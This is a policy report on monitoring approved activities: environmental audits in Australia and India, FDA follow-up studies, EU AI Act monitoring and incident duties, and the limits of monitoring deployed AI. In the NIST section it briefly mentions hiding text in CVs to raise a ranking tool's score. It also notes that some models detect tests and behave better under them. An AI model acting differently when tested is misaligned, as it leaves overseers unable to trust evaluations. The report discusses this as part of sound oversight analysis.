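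In its 2020 audit, the Australian National Audit Office examined a sample of 43 approvals from 2015 to 2019 and found that 34 (79 percent) had at least one condition that broke the department's own drafting guidelines or contained a clerical error. Some of these errors were surely harmless, but more seriously, 15 of 39 approvals lacked one of the standard administrative conditions or had a weakened version. Some did not require the company to report that work had started. One approval from 2011 had so many mistakes that it was not legally valid, and the department took four years to notice.

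The department also had no procedure for checking that companies had met the requirements for starting work. It did not reliably know which projects had started. Fifty-five companies had submitted annual reports on work in progress that the department's records did not show as started.

The two audits show that the department could not have known how much damage weak enforcement did to the animals and plants. The audits did not measure that damage themselves.

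### What the auditors found in India

The Indian audit was broader and found worse results. It examined 352 projects that the environment ministry had approved between 2008 and 2012. Between 4 and 57 percent of the projects had failed to comply, depending on the condition. The company's own environmental measurements, such as those of air or water, were inadequate at 71 projects, and monitoring by outside bodies had problems at 201.

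The ministry's regional offices were supposed to catch this. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Post Environment Clearance Monitoring by Regional Offices* (2016), they had monitored only 147 of the 352 projects. They had filled 15 of their 41 posts for scientists and had around 22,500 projects to monitor. At the ministry's norm of 60 projects per scientist per year, 15 scientists would have needed 25 years to monitor every project once. The one scientist at the Chandigarh office reportedly monitored 204 projects in a year, which would leave little time for each.

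Companies had to send a compliance report every six months. In June 2015, 43 to 78 percent of the reports due were missing at the offices with complete figures. At the Bhopal office, 22 of the 48 sampled projects had never sent one. The auditors also checked 15 companies that had to publish their reports online, and none had done so.

The regional offices had no power to act on a breach and could only report it to the ministry. The ministry could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it told Parliament in July 2016 that it had imposed no penalties for breached conditions in the previous two years. When the auditors asked for its files on the sampled projects, it could produce only five. It also supplied 13 files in which it had formally asked a company to explain itself. Eight of those companies had not replied, and nobody had sent them a reminder.

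If sampling has a 0.7 chance of detecting harm and officials look at only 42 percent of projects, as they did here, the overall chance of detection is at most 0.29 unless someone outside the regulator reports the harm. That is too low to justify going ahead in the worked example, which required 0.375.

### Reforms up to 2026

Both governments accepted many of the criticisms, but neither fixed the problem quickly. By 2017 the Australian department had carried out three of the five recommendations from 2014 and part of the other two, yet the 2020 audit still found serious failings.

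A law passed in late 2025 made a larger change by creating a national environmental regulator separate from the department. The National EPA's *Next tranche of environment protection reforms and National Environmental Standards* (2026) announced the start of the regulator's main powers, including the higher fines and the stop orders. The new compliance audit, one of the few powers anywhere aimed directly at wrong forecasts, may prove more useful than either. The regulator can use it to check whether a company is keeping to its conditions and whether the project is having a much greater impact than the assessment predicted.

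The new regulator issued its first stop order in October 2026. Barker (2026), in *Murray Watt's EPBC announcement raises more questions than answers*, reports that the order halted clearing on 1,600 hectares at a Queensland cattle station because the regulator thought soil washing off the land could harm the Great Barrier Reef. The regulator called the clearing unauthorised, so the case doesn't show how it will deal with a company that has an approval but ignores its monitoring conditions. More of the reform took effect on 1 December 2026. Beef Central's *Warning as EPBC laws come into effect today* (2026) reports that the leader of the Nationals, a party with a rural base, called the new guidelines confusing and unfair to farmers.

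Larger fines will not fix the vague conditions in old approvals, because a court cannot fine a company A$825 million for a "significant increase" that nobody can define. The regulator should rewrite the worst conditions. The law has long allowed this in some circumstances, and the 2014 auditors wanted the department to do it more often.

In 2023, India's Parliament replaced prison terms for many environmental offences with fines of up to 1.5 million rupees (less than $20,000). Officials can impose these fines without a criminal trial, so they may actually use them, but even the maximum would be a trivial expense for a large mine. The 2025 rules on random assignment of auditors address a different problem, dishonest reports, but they will help little if nobody at the ministry reads what the auditors send.

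### Counting unfinished studies of medicines

Most governments keep no central list of the environmental monitoring that companies must do, so it is hard to say how often companies neglect it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does keep such a list for medicines. Trials can miss rare side effects, so the FDA often asks for more research after approving a drug. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes studies the law requires from those a company has merely agreed to do.

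Before 2007 the FDA had only limited power to require such studies. A law passed that year let it order studies of possible serious risks, with fines for companies that fail to comply. The law also made the agency review its backlog of unfinished studies. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, the agency's records listed 63 percent of the backlog as not yet started, but consultants found that the true figure was 14 percent. Companies had already submitted or completed half of the studies, so enforcement based on the agency's records would have targeted the wrong companies.

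The records are now much better. In fiscal year 2024, the latest with figures, 1,147 of the 1,636 open required studies were on schedule, according to *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026). The other 489, or 30 percent, were not. Companies must also send the FDA a yearly progress report for each product with unfinished studies. Of the 750 reports due that year, 101 did not arrive within the year.

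The figure of 70 percent on schedule slightly overstates how well companies keep to their deadlines, because it includes studies that the FDA had only just ordered and that had hardly had time to be late. Following the studies ordered in a single year is more informative. Of the 316 studies that the FDA ordered in 2018, companies had completed 112 (35 percent) by 2024, and 75 (24 percent) were delayed. The rest had some other status, such as in progress and on schedule, or dropped with the FDA's agreement.

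The FDA generally measures a study's progress against the original timetable, even if it has since agreed to a new one, so a "delayed" study does not always mean that the company has misbehaved. This makes the record look worse than it would otherwise, but it is a good rule, because a study that kept getting extensions could otherwise run ten years past its original deadline and still be counted as on schedule.

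### Accelerated approval and Makena

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that it benefits patients. The approval is based on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For example, a cancer drug may be approved because it shrinks tumours, though it may not help people live longer. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out diligently.

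This is an unusually clear example of going ahead with an activity while monitoring it, because it has a definite question, a required study and a stated consequence. Even so, enforcement can take a long time, as the Makena case shows.

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in February 2011, largely because of a single trial with 463 women. Just over a third of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo. The FDA accepted the length of the pregnancy as a surrogate for the babies' health, and required a confirmatory trial to show whether the babies were healthier.

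That trial enrolled about 1,700 women and ran from 2009 to 2018. The results, released in March 2019, showed no benefit. Eleven percent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those on the placebo. About 5 or 6 percent of the babies in each group died or had serious complications.

The approval itself contributed to the delay and made the trial's result easier to dispute. Medical societies recommended the hormone, so an American woman at risk had little reason to join a trial in which she had a one in three chance of getting a placebo. The researchers found most of their participants abroad, chiefly in Russia and Ukraine. The manufacturer then argued that these women were at lower risk than American patients, so the result might not apply to American patients.

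It took another four years to remove the drug:

- In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal.
- In October 2020 the agency's drug centre proposed it, and the company asked for a hearing.
- In October 2022, after the hearing, a panel voted 14 to one for withdrawal.
- In April 2023 the FDA withdrew the approval, more than 12 years after granting it.

There have been other cases like Makena. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

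In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Congress also required companies to report progress every six months and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawal. The faster procedure might have shortened Makena's last four years. It is less clear that requiring an early start would have made a difference, since the Makena trial was already running when the FDA approved the drug. Having most of the women enrolled by then would have helped. A trial could count as under way with anywhere from one patient enrolled to all of them, so the power is much more useful if the FDA insists on nearly full enrollment.

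### Why regulators rarely take a product away

People who use a product will defend it, and they are much easier to identify than the people who would be better off without it. The FDA faced this problem with midodrine, a drug for people who faint because their blood pressure drops when they stand up. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 1996. By August 2010 no trial had confirmed a benefit, and the agency proposed to withdraw the drug. This was the first time it had proposed a withdrawal because a company had not completed the required studies. About 100,000 Americans had used midodrine the year before. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the FDA said that the drug would remain available while companies gathered more data.

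The protesters had a point. Research on whether midodrine worked was unfinished, and nobody had shown that it didn't. Some patients were sure that it kept them on their feet, and there were few alternatives.

It can be reasonable to tolerate a risk in an existing activity that would have justified refusing a new one. In the worked decision, the authority should refuse an unmonitored project if the chance of harm is above one in six. Now suppose that the project is already running, that the same gain of 10 or loss of 50 still lies ahead, and that closing it would cost another 15 because workers lose their jobs and customers have to find another supplier. Closing is then worthwhile only if

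50*p* > 10(1 − *p*) + 15

which means a chance of harm above 42 percent. The evidence has not changed and neither have the authority's values. But dependence on the project has more than doubled the risk that the authority should accept. An operator that understands this will want to hire people and sign up customers as fast as it can. The same logic protects a dam once farmers have planted orchards that rely on its water.

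Approvals that lapse are easier to withdraw, but withdrawal is still difficult. In 2014, the EU conditionally approved Translarna, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in boys. In September 2023, the European Medicines Agency recommended against renewing the approval because later trials had not confirmed that the drug worked. Families and the company fought the recommendation. The European Commission asked the agency to reconsider it, then let the approval end in March 2025, but noted that national governments could still allow supplies for patients already taking the drug.

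Withdrawal is much more common when nobody depends heavily on the approval. In recent years, companies have voluntarily withdrawn accelerated approvals for several cancer treatments after confirmatory trials failed. Most of those drugs stayed on sale for other cancers, so the companies lost one approved use but kept the product. Patients often had other treatments.

### Strict deadlines or patience?

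The argument for strict deadlines is that a company has little incentive to finish a trial that could end sales of its product and would change little if it succeeded. In its best years Makena brought in more than $300 million, so a year's delay was worth far more than the trial was likely to cost. For the safety studies that the FDA can order under the 2007 law, the fine for a continuing violation is capped at $10 million per proceeding, which Makena would have brought in within two weeks at that rate.

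There is also a serious argument for patience, since some studies are slow for reasons that no company controls. A disease may have only a few hundred patients in the world, or the harm may take ten years to appear. Hurrying such a study can destroy its value. If a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, and the company stops with half the patients to meet a strict deadline, the chance drops to about 51 percent. If a failed trial led automatically to withdrawal, patients would lose almost half of the effective drugs tested this way.

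This is a good reason not to impose a fixed date for the final answer. The FDA can allow more time if patients are scarce and still be strict about what a company controls, such as when it submits its study plan, how many clinics it opens and whether it sends in its progress reports. A company that wants an extension should have to publish the reason, and the regulator should limit the number of people exposed in the meantime, for instance by restricting the drug to patients who have no alternative.

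Environmental monitoring offers fewer good reasons for delay than clinical trials do, because it does not require recruiting patients. Some effects may take decades of sampling to detect, but each year's samples are due on a known date, and apart from an occasional flood there is seldom a good reason to miss one. Difficulty finding rare patients cannot explain the half-yearly reports missing from the Indian offices. Strict deadlines for duties like these place little burden on honest operators, but they work only if someone at the regulator notices when one has passed.

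## What does the law require of those who supply and use high-risk AI systems?

The EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system to monitor it for as long as anyone uses it. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and stop using it if it looks dangerous. Both must report serious incidents, and the authorities can order a correction or a recall. But these duties probably won't apply until December 2027, and the Act lets the supplier make most of the decisions about what to measure.

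The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission publishes the current text online, article by article.

### Which systems, and which companies?

Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product. AI for robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is if its use is listed in the Act's third annex. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates people's credit. A company can still conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only does a narrow clerical task. The company then has to write down its reasoning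 before the launch and register the system.

The 2026 amendments narrowed the rule for products. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger someone. In a lift, the rules would probably not cover software that saves electricity by choosing where the empty car waits, but they would cover software that checks whether the doorway is clear.

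The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses it, unless the use is personal. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, publishes both definitions. If a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain puts its own name on the tool, or modifies it substantially, it becomes the provider. The software company must then tell the chain, among other things, about the tool's "known limitations and failure modes".

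Unlike a mine, most AI systems with a listed use do not need a permit. The provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a check by an outside body. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file that the provider keeps, so officials may not read it until something has gone wrong.

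### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

The Act lists the minimum contents of the logs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for a CV-ranking tool, so the provider decides which events are relevant.

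Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for harms that only show up across many decisions. An employer that reviews its hiring once a year could already have deleted the logs from the first half of the year. A regulator could argue that a hiring tool's purpose requires keeping logs for more than six months, but the Act doesn't specify a longer period.

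Keeping ordinary logs for longer might not be enough either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on workflows that combine people and AI, argues that such logs record inputs, outputs, times and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. A log might show that a recruiter accepted the tool's ranking at 10:42 but not whether she had read any of the CVs. The paper concludes that these logs do not satisfy Article 12 for such workflows. The practical point is a good one, but the legal conclusion stretches the wording of Article 12, which is about events in the system.

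### The provider's monitoring plan

The central duty is in Article 72, which requires the provider to set up a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects, documents and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring system must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A provider that only waits for complaints would probably fall short, because it would not be collecting data actively.

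The data must let the provider evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. This is closer to monitoring compliance than to monitoring effects. For example, a CV-ranking tool used by every large employer in a town could remain as accurate as documented and still change who finds work there.

The definition of a monitoring system in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* supports a broader reading, because it refers to reviewing "experience gained from the use" of a system to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The technical requirements also include risk management, under which the provider must evaluate new risks that the monitoring reveals. A provider that tested only accuracy would therefore have a weak case that it had complied, although no article requires it to find out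 who was hired.

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, applicants now use chatbots to write their CVs, and a ranking tool trained on CVs that people wrote themselves might start to favour one chatbot's style. According to the Act's preamble, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring is key for systems that continue to learn after launch.

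The weak point is that providers are not guaranteed the data they need. Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, so deployers are not obliged to provide any. A separate article requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", which is much weaker than a duty to send back regular results. If the software company runs the tool on its own servers, it will have the rankings, but only the supermarket knows whom it interviewed and hired. The software company has to negotiate for that information in its contracts, and a large customer can refuse.

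The law is firmer about the provider's own suppliers. If the CV-ranking tool uses another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

The monitoring duty does not cover police forces' sensitive operational data. This exception is understandable, since disclosing details of a live investigation could endanger people. But the provider of a face-recognition system may therefore learn least about the uses in which a mistake can lead to an arrest.

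### What deployers have to do

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions do not mention comparing the results for men and women, an employer could argue that the Act does not require this comparison, although discrimination law may give the employer other reasons to make it.

If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and "shall suspend the use of that system". It does not need proof of the risk. If the supermarket chain noticed that the tool had put almost every applicant over 50 in the bottom half of its rankings for three months, it would probably have to switch the tool off while somebody investigated.

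The Act sets no number for this, however, and a manager with 400 vacancies may well decide that the pattern is a coincidence. The rule also works only if the deployer has looked at applicants' ages.

Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty for deployers more easily than others can, by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules may or may not lead anyone to examine how the AI system treats borrowers.

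### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies one has to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider has to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. Article 73 sets these limits:

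| Incident | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. A report on a death is due as soon as anyone at the provider or deployer suspects that the system caused it, even though the outer limit is longer for a death than for a power cut. In other cases the provider must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and it can send an incomplete report first.

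The reporting deadlines run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. This works well enough when a surgical robot injures a patient, but less well when a hiring tool discriminates, because no rejected applicant can see the pattern and a provider that never compares results across groups may never become aware of it. The deadlines' effectiveness therefore depends on how well the system is monitored.

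The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". The Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025, and the Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. This rule is sensible for software, because an engineer can fix a fault in an hour and destroy the evidence in the process. The authority then has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of every serious incident.

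The AI Act adds little in industries that already have their own reporting systems. Under Article 73, the provider of a medical device that uses AI has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. It reports deaths and injuries under the older rules on medical devices.

### Correction, withdrawal and recall

A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it without waiting for an order. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers the copies that customers already use.

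If the provider does nothing, Article 79 gives the authority a procedure:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to consider that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
3. If not, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period of at most 15 working days.
4. If the company does not take adequate action, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country, or withdraws or recalls it, and informs the other member states.
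5. If no other member state or the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

The second step has no deadline, so an authority with two specialists and a complicated system to examine could spend a year on it before the 15 days begin.

A system can also comply with every requirement and still do harm. Article 82 lets the authority order the company to remove the risk in such cases. Many environmental laws lack a similar power.

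The 2026 amendments put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. If Google sold a CV-ranking tool based on its Gemini model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office. A supermarket using the tool would still answer to its national authority. A national authority that suspects such a provider of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to take action, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

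The arrangement makes sense because few national regulators could examine a frontier model by themselves. But four months is a long time if the tool is rejecting qualified people every day.

### What changed in July 2026

Accounts of the amending regulation give different adoption dates because they refer to different steps. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

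The regulation left Articles 12, 16, 26, 73 and 79 unchanged. Its main effects on monitoring were to postpone the rules and weaken the requirements for monitoring plans. The original Article 72, which Springlex's *Article 72* reproduces, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans, with a list of elements to include, by 2 February 2026. After that date passed, the European Parliament and Council replaced the binding template with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The stated benefit is "more flexibility" for providers to design monitoring that suits their organisation.

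| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and template for monitoring plans due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to regulated products, 12 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The postponement covers only the chapter of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets out the requirements for them. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date incident reporting came into force. But both articles apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The duties have therefore probably been in force since August 2026 without yet applying to any system.

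Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The high-risk rules cover a system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A single sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. If the software company sells its CV-ranking tool to one customer in November 2027 and never redesigns it, a private employer could buy the same tool in 2032 and nobody would have a duty under the Act to monitor it.

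The exemption spares companies from reworking products they built before the rules were clear. It also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including changes that would make the tool fairer. Few companies can sell the same software for five years without a redesign, so the number of exempt systems should shrink quite fast.

Machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission must add requirements for AI in machines to the EU's machinery law, including ones that reflect Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements where existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

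### How a failure to monitor leads to a fine

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets out the fines. The main tier is up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 lists the articles whose breach can lead to such a fine, and Articles 72 and 73 are not on the list. A provider's failure to monitor seems to get there indirectly:

1. Article 99 allows fines for breaches of Article 16.
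2. Article 16 requires the provider to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17.
3. Article 17 requires that quality management system to include "the setting-up, implementation and maintenance" of monitoring under Article 72.

So a provider that never sets up its monitoring, or lets it lapse, also breaks Article 16. The argument is weaker when a provider fails to report a single incident, because Article 17 only requires it to have reporting procedures. A provider that had good procedures but ignored them once could argue that it had complied with Article 17.

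National law may close this gap. The amended Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, so a country can directly punish a failure to report an incident. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can directly impose the same fines for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". It can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day that it fails to obey a decision.

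The rules are simpler for deployers because Article 26 is itself on the list of provisions whose breach can lead to a fine. A supermarket that keeps using a tool it should have suspended can therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to firms somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. For a company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million, which is still a serious sum for a firm that size. These fines depend on the high-risk rules, which do not apply to listed uses until December 2027, so nobody can be fined for poor monitoring of those uses before then.

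### Technical standards

Companies would normally look to a technical standard to learn what adequate monitoring involves. The most useful kind in EU law is a harmonised standard, because a company that follows one can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting several for the AI Act. The Commission asked for the one on quality management to include post-market monitoring, and a draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026 the amending regulation still gave "the delayed availability of standards" as a reason for postponing the rules.

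ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. It requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, by which methods and when. Following it will make a company's process more orderly, but the standard does not specify what the provider of a CV-ranking tool should measure, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

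### American rules

US federal agencies have a comparable duty when they use AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact, and monitor them afterwards for poor performance and harm. They had a year to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

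The memorandum's rules on stopping the use of a system are about as strict as those in Article 26. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing. The memorandum also carries no fines and does not govern how private companies use AI. A later administration can replace it, and it itself replaced a version from 2024.

Requirements vary among US states. Colorado came closest to the EU in 2024 with a law that required deployers to review their systems for discrimination every year. Its legislators postponed that law and then, in 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. In Texas, the attorney general can demand a description of how a company monitors its AI system after launch, but the company has no general duty to monitor. California requires employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years, compared with the AI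 Act's minimum of six months for logs.

New York City has the most definite rule. An employer there may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer has to publish a summary of the audit. The rule is much narrower than Article 72 and doesn't require testing for bias by age or disability, but an employer can tell from reading it what the auditor has to calculate.

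### Too demanding or too vague?

The most common complaint about the EU rules is that they are too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they only gave the EU more time. Article 17 alone lists 13 aspects that a quality management system must cover, and a company of ten people must cover all of them, though in a simpler form. Parliament and the Council accepted that the burden was "heavier than expected".

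This criticism applies more to the Act as a whole than to its monitoring duty. Article 72 sets no minimum amount of data, and the provider can scale the work to the risk. A company that already monitors a medical device can add the required monitoring to its existing system.

The opposite complaint is that the duty has too little content. Article 72 does not specify how often to measure, which groups to compare, what to compare the results with, or what result requires a response. It also does not require the provider to publish anything. One company might obtain hiring results from every customer each quarter and check them for bias, while a competitor runs the same accuracy test once a year, and both could plausibly claim to comply. The legislators partly conceded this when they recognised "the need to offer clarity" about what providers have to do, but the guidance is due only three months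 before the first rules apply, and its template will be voluntary.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the details open. A surgical robot and an exam-scoring tool need different measurements, and a detailed form could reduce monitoring to paperwork. Some systems are also very hard to monitor once they are in use, so a detailed rule could require monitoring that is impossible to do.

Still, a binding template could have required every provider to state which harms it is looking for, the smallest harm its data could reveal, and what result would make it change or withdraw the system, without dictating the measurements. This would take a careful company little extra time, since it has to answer those questions anyway, and an official could quickly see if a careless company hadn't answered them. Vague rules also cost careful companies money, because they have to pay lawyers to guess how much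 monitoring is enough, while a careless competitor saves money by guessing low.

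## How well can AI systems be monitored once they are in use?

Monitoring what an AI system does is fairly easy, because software can record every input and output, but finding out what happened as a result is much harder. An employer can count how many women its CV-ranking tool put on the shortlist, but it usually never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The best measured evidence comes from hospitals, where outside researchers needed years to show that several widely used tools performed worse than their maker had reported.

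### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broad survey of the subject in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six kinds, which would cover questions like these for a CV-ranking tool:

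| Kind of monitoring | Example |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the tool still rank qualified people highly? |
| Operational | Does it return its rankings on time on the busiest day? |
| Human factors | Do recruiters read the CVs or just accept the ranking? |
| Security | Can applicants raise their score by hiding text in a CV? |
| Compliance | Does the employer keep the logs for as long as the law requires? |
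| Large-scale impacts | Does the tool put a whole group of people at a disadvantage? |

Only the last of these comes close to monitoring effects on the world. Even there, the survey mainly covers properties of the system and leaves out wider social and economic trends, such as who finds work in a town.

Five kinds of obstacles make AI systems hard to monitor once they are in use. Practitioners have no trusted guidelines or methods, so they often don't know what to measure. Each firm sees only part of the data. The technology changes quickly. Incentives are weak, since customers may not pay for monitoring and companies gain little from reporting their own incidents. And monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. One participant said it was unclear what should happen after somebody detects an anomaly. Many of the American adaptive management plans failed in court because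 of the same gap.

Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners said about monitoring but did not measure how well it works. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme, working mostly from notes. Practitioners could have many complaints even if monitoring works tolerably well. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models can detect tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, just as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them than on the road.

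### The correct answer often never arrives

Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants, the employer hires the top 100, and 90 of them do well. The employer's records would look the same whether 100 or 700 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well, so the employer can't tell from the 90% success rate among its hires how often the tool is right overall.

When outcomes can be observed only for people who were accepted, researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in loans, school admissions and bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released them. The paper also shows the danger of updating a model using only data on the people it accepted. In a simplified example, everyone the model accepts turns out well, so the data always favour the most extreme version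 of the model. Even for accepted people, the outcome may not be known for some time. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that it can take years to learn whether a borrower repays.

One solution is to accept some people at random, although, as with the exploratory oil wells, an organization can get the information only by taking the risk. If the employer hired 60 of the 900 rejected applicants by lottery and half of them did well, the share of all 900 who would do well would probably be between 37 and 63 percent. The employer would have to pay 60 salaries and would still have only a rough estimate. A lender who tried this would expect to lose money on some of the loans.

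Some useful checks don't require data on outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that anyone with the records can compare how often a system selects people from different groups. This shows whether the tool shortlists women less often than men, but not whether the women it rejected were as good as the men it accepted.

In medicine, the outcome is often visible, but the prediction changes it because clinicians act on a warning to prevent what it predicts, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would get much worse without treatment, and doctors prevent this in 60 of them. The records then show that only 20 of the 100 got worse, so a tool that was right about 80 patients appears to have been right about only 20. The environmental audits had the same problem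 with the factory smell that a company prevented because the assessment had predicted it.

### The inputs change, and so does the system

An AI system's performance can decline even when the system itself hasn't changed. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 interview study, gives the example of a hospital that changes its scanner or scanning protocol. The AI tool was trained on images that looked slightly different, so it may miss things it used to find. A sudden change in how common a disease is can have a similar effect, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

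Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that reach a system, such as different people or, as with the new scanner, different images. Concept drift is a change in what the inputs indicate, though they may look the same. For example, a six-month gap in a CV might have been informative to an employer in 2019 but much less so in 2021, after so many people had lost their jobs at once.

Covariate shift is easier to detect than concept drift, because a provider can compare this month's inputs with last year's without knowing any outcomes. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and concept drift may occur without one.

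Providers also change the systems themselves. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. Suppose an employer needs six months of results to judge whether a hiring tool is fair, and the provider replaces the underlying language model every three months. The employer will never have enough data on any one version, and most of what it studied will be out of use by the time it reaches a conclusion. It can pool the results from several versions, but then it can miss an unfair version if the others are fair.

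According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, nobody systematically re-evaluates most AI tools in clinical use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review, cites research in which only about 9 percent of FDA-approved healthcare models came with a plan for monitoring after launch.

### Data that other people hold, and data that nobody should read

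A company that develops a language model often doesn't know what its customers have built with it, just as the provider of a hiring tool may not know whom its customers hired. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers don't know how a model is used unless a deployer monitors this and passes the information on. Deployers may not know either. If staff paste customers' letters into a chatbot on their own phones, their employer has no log to examine.

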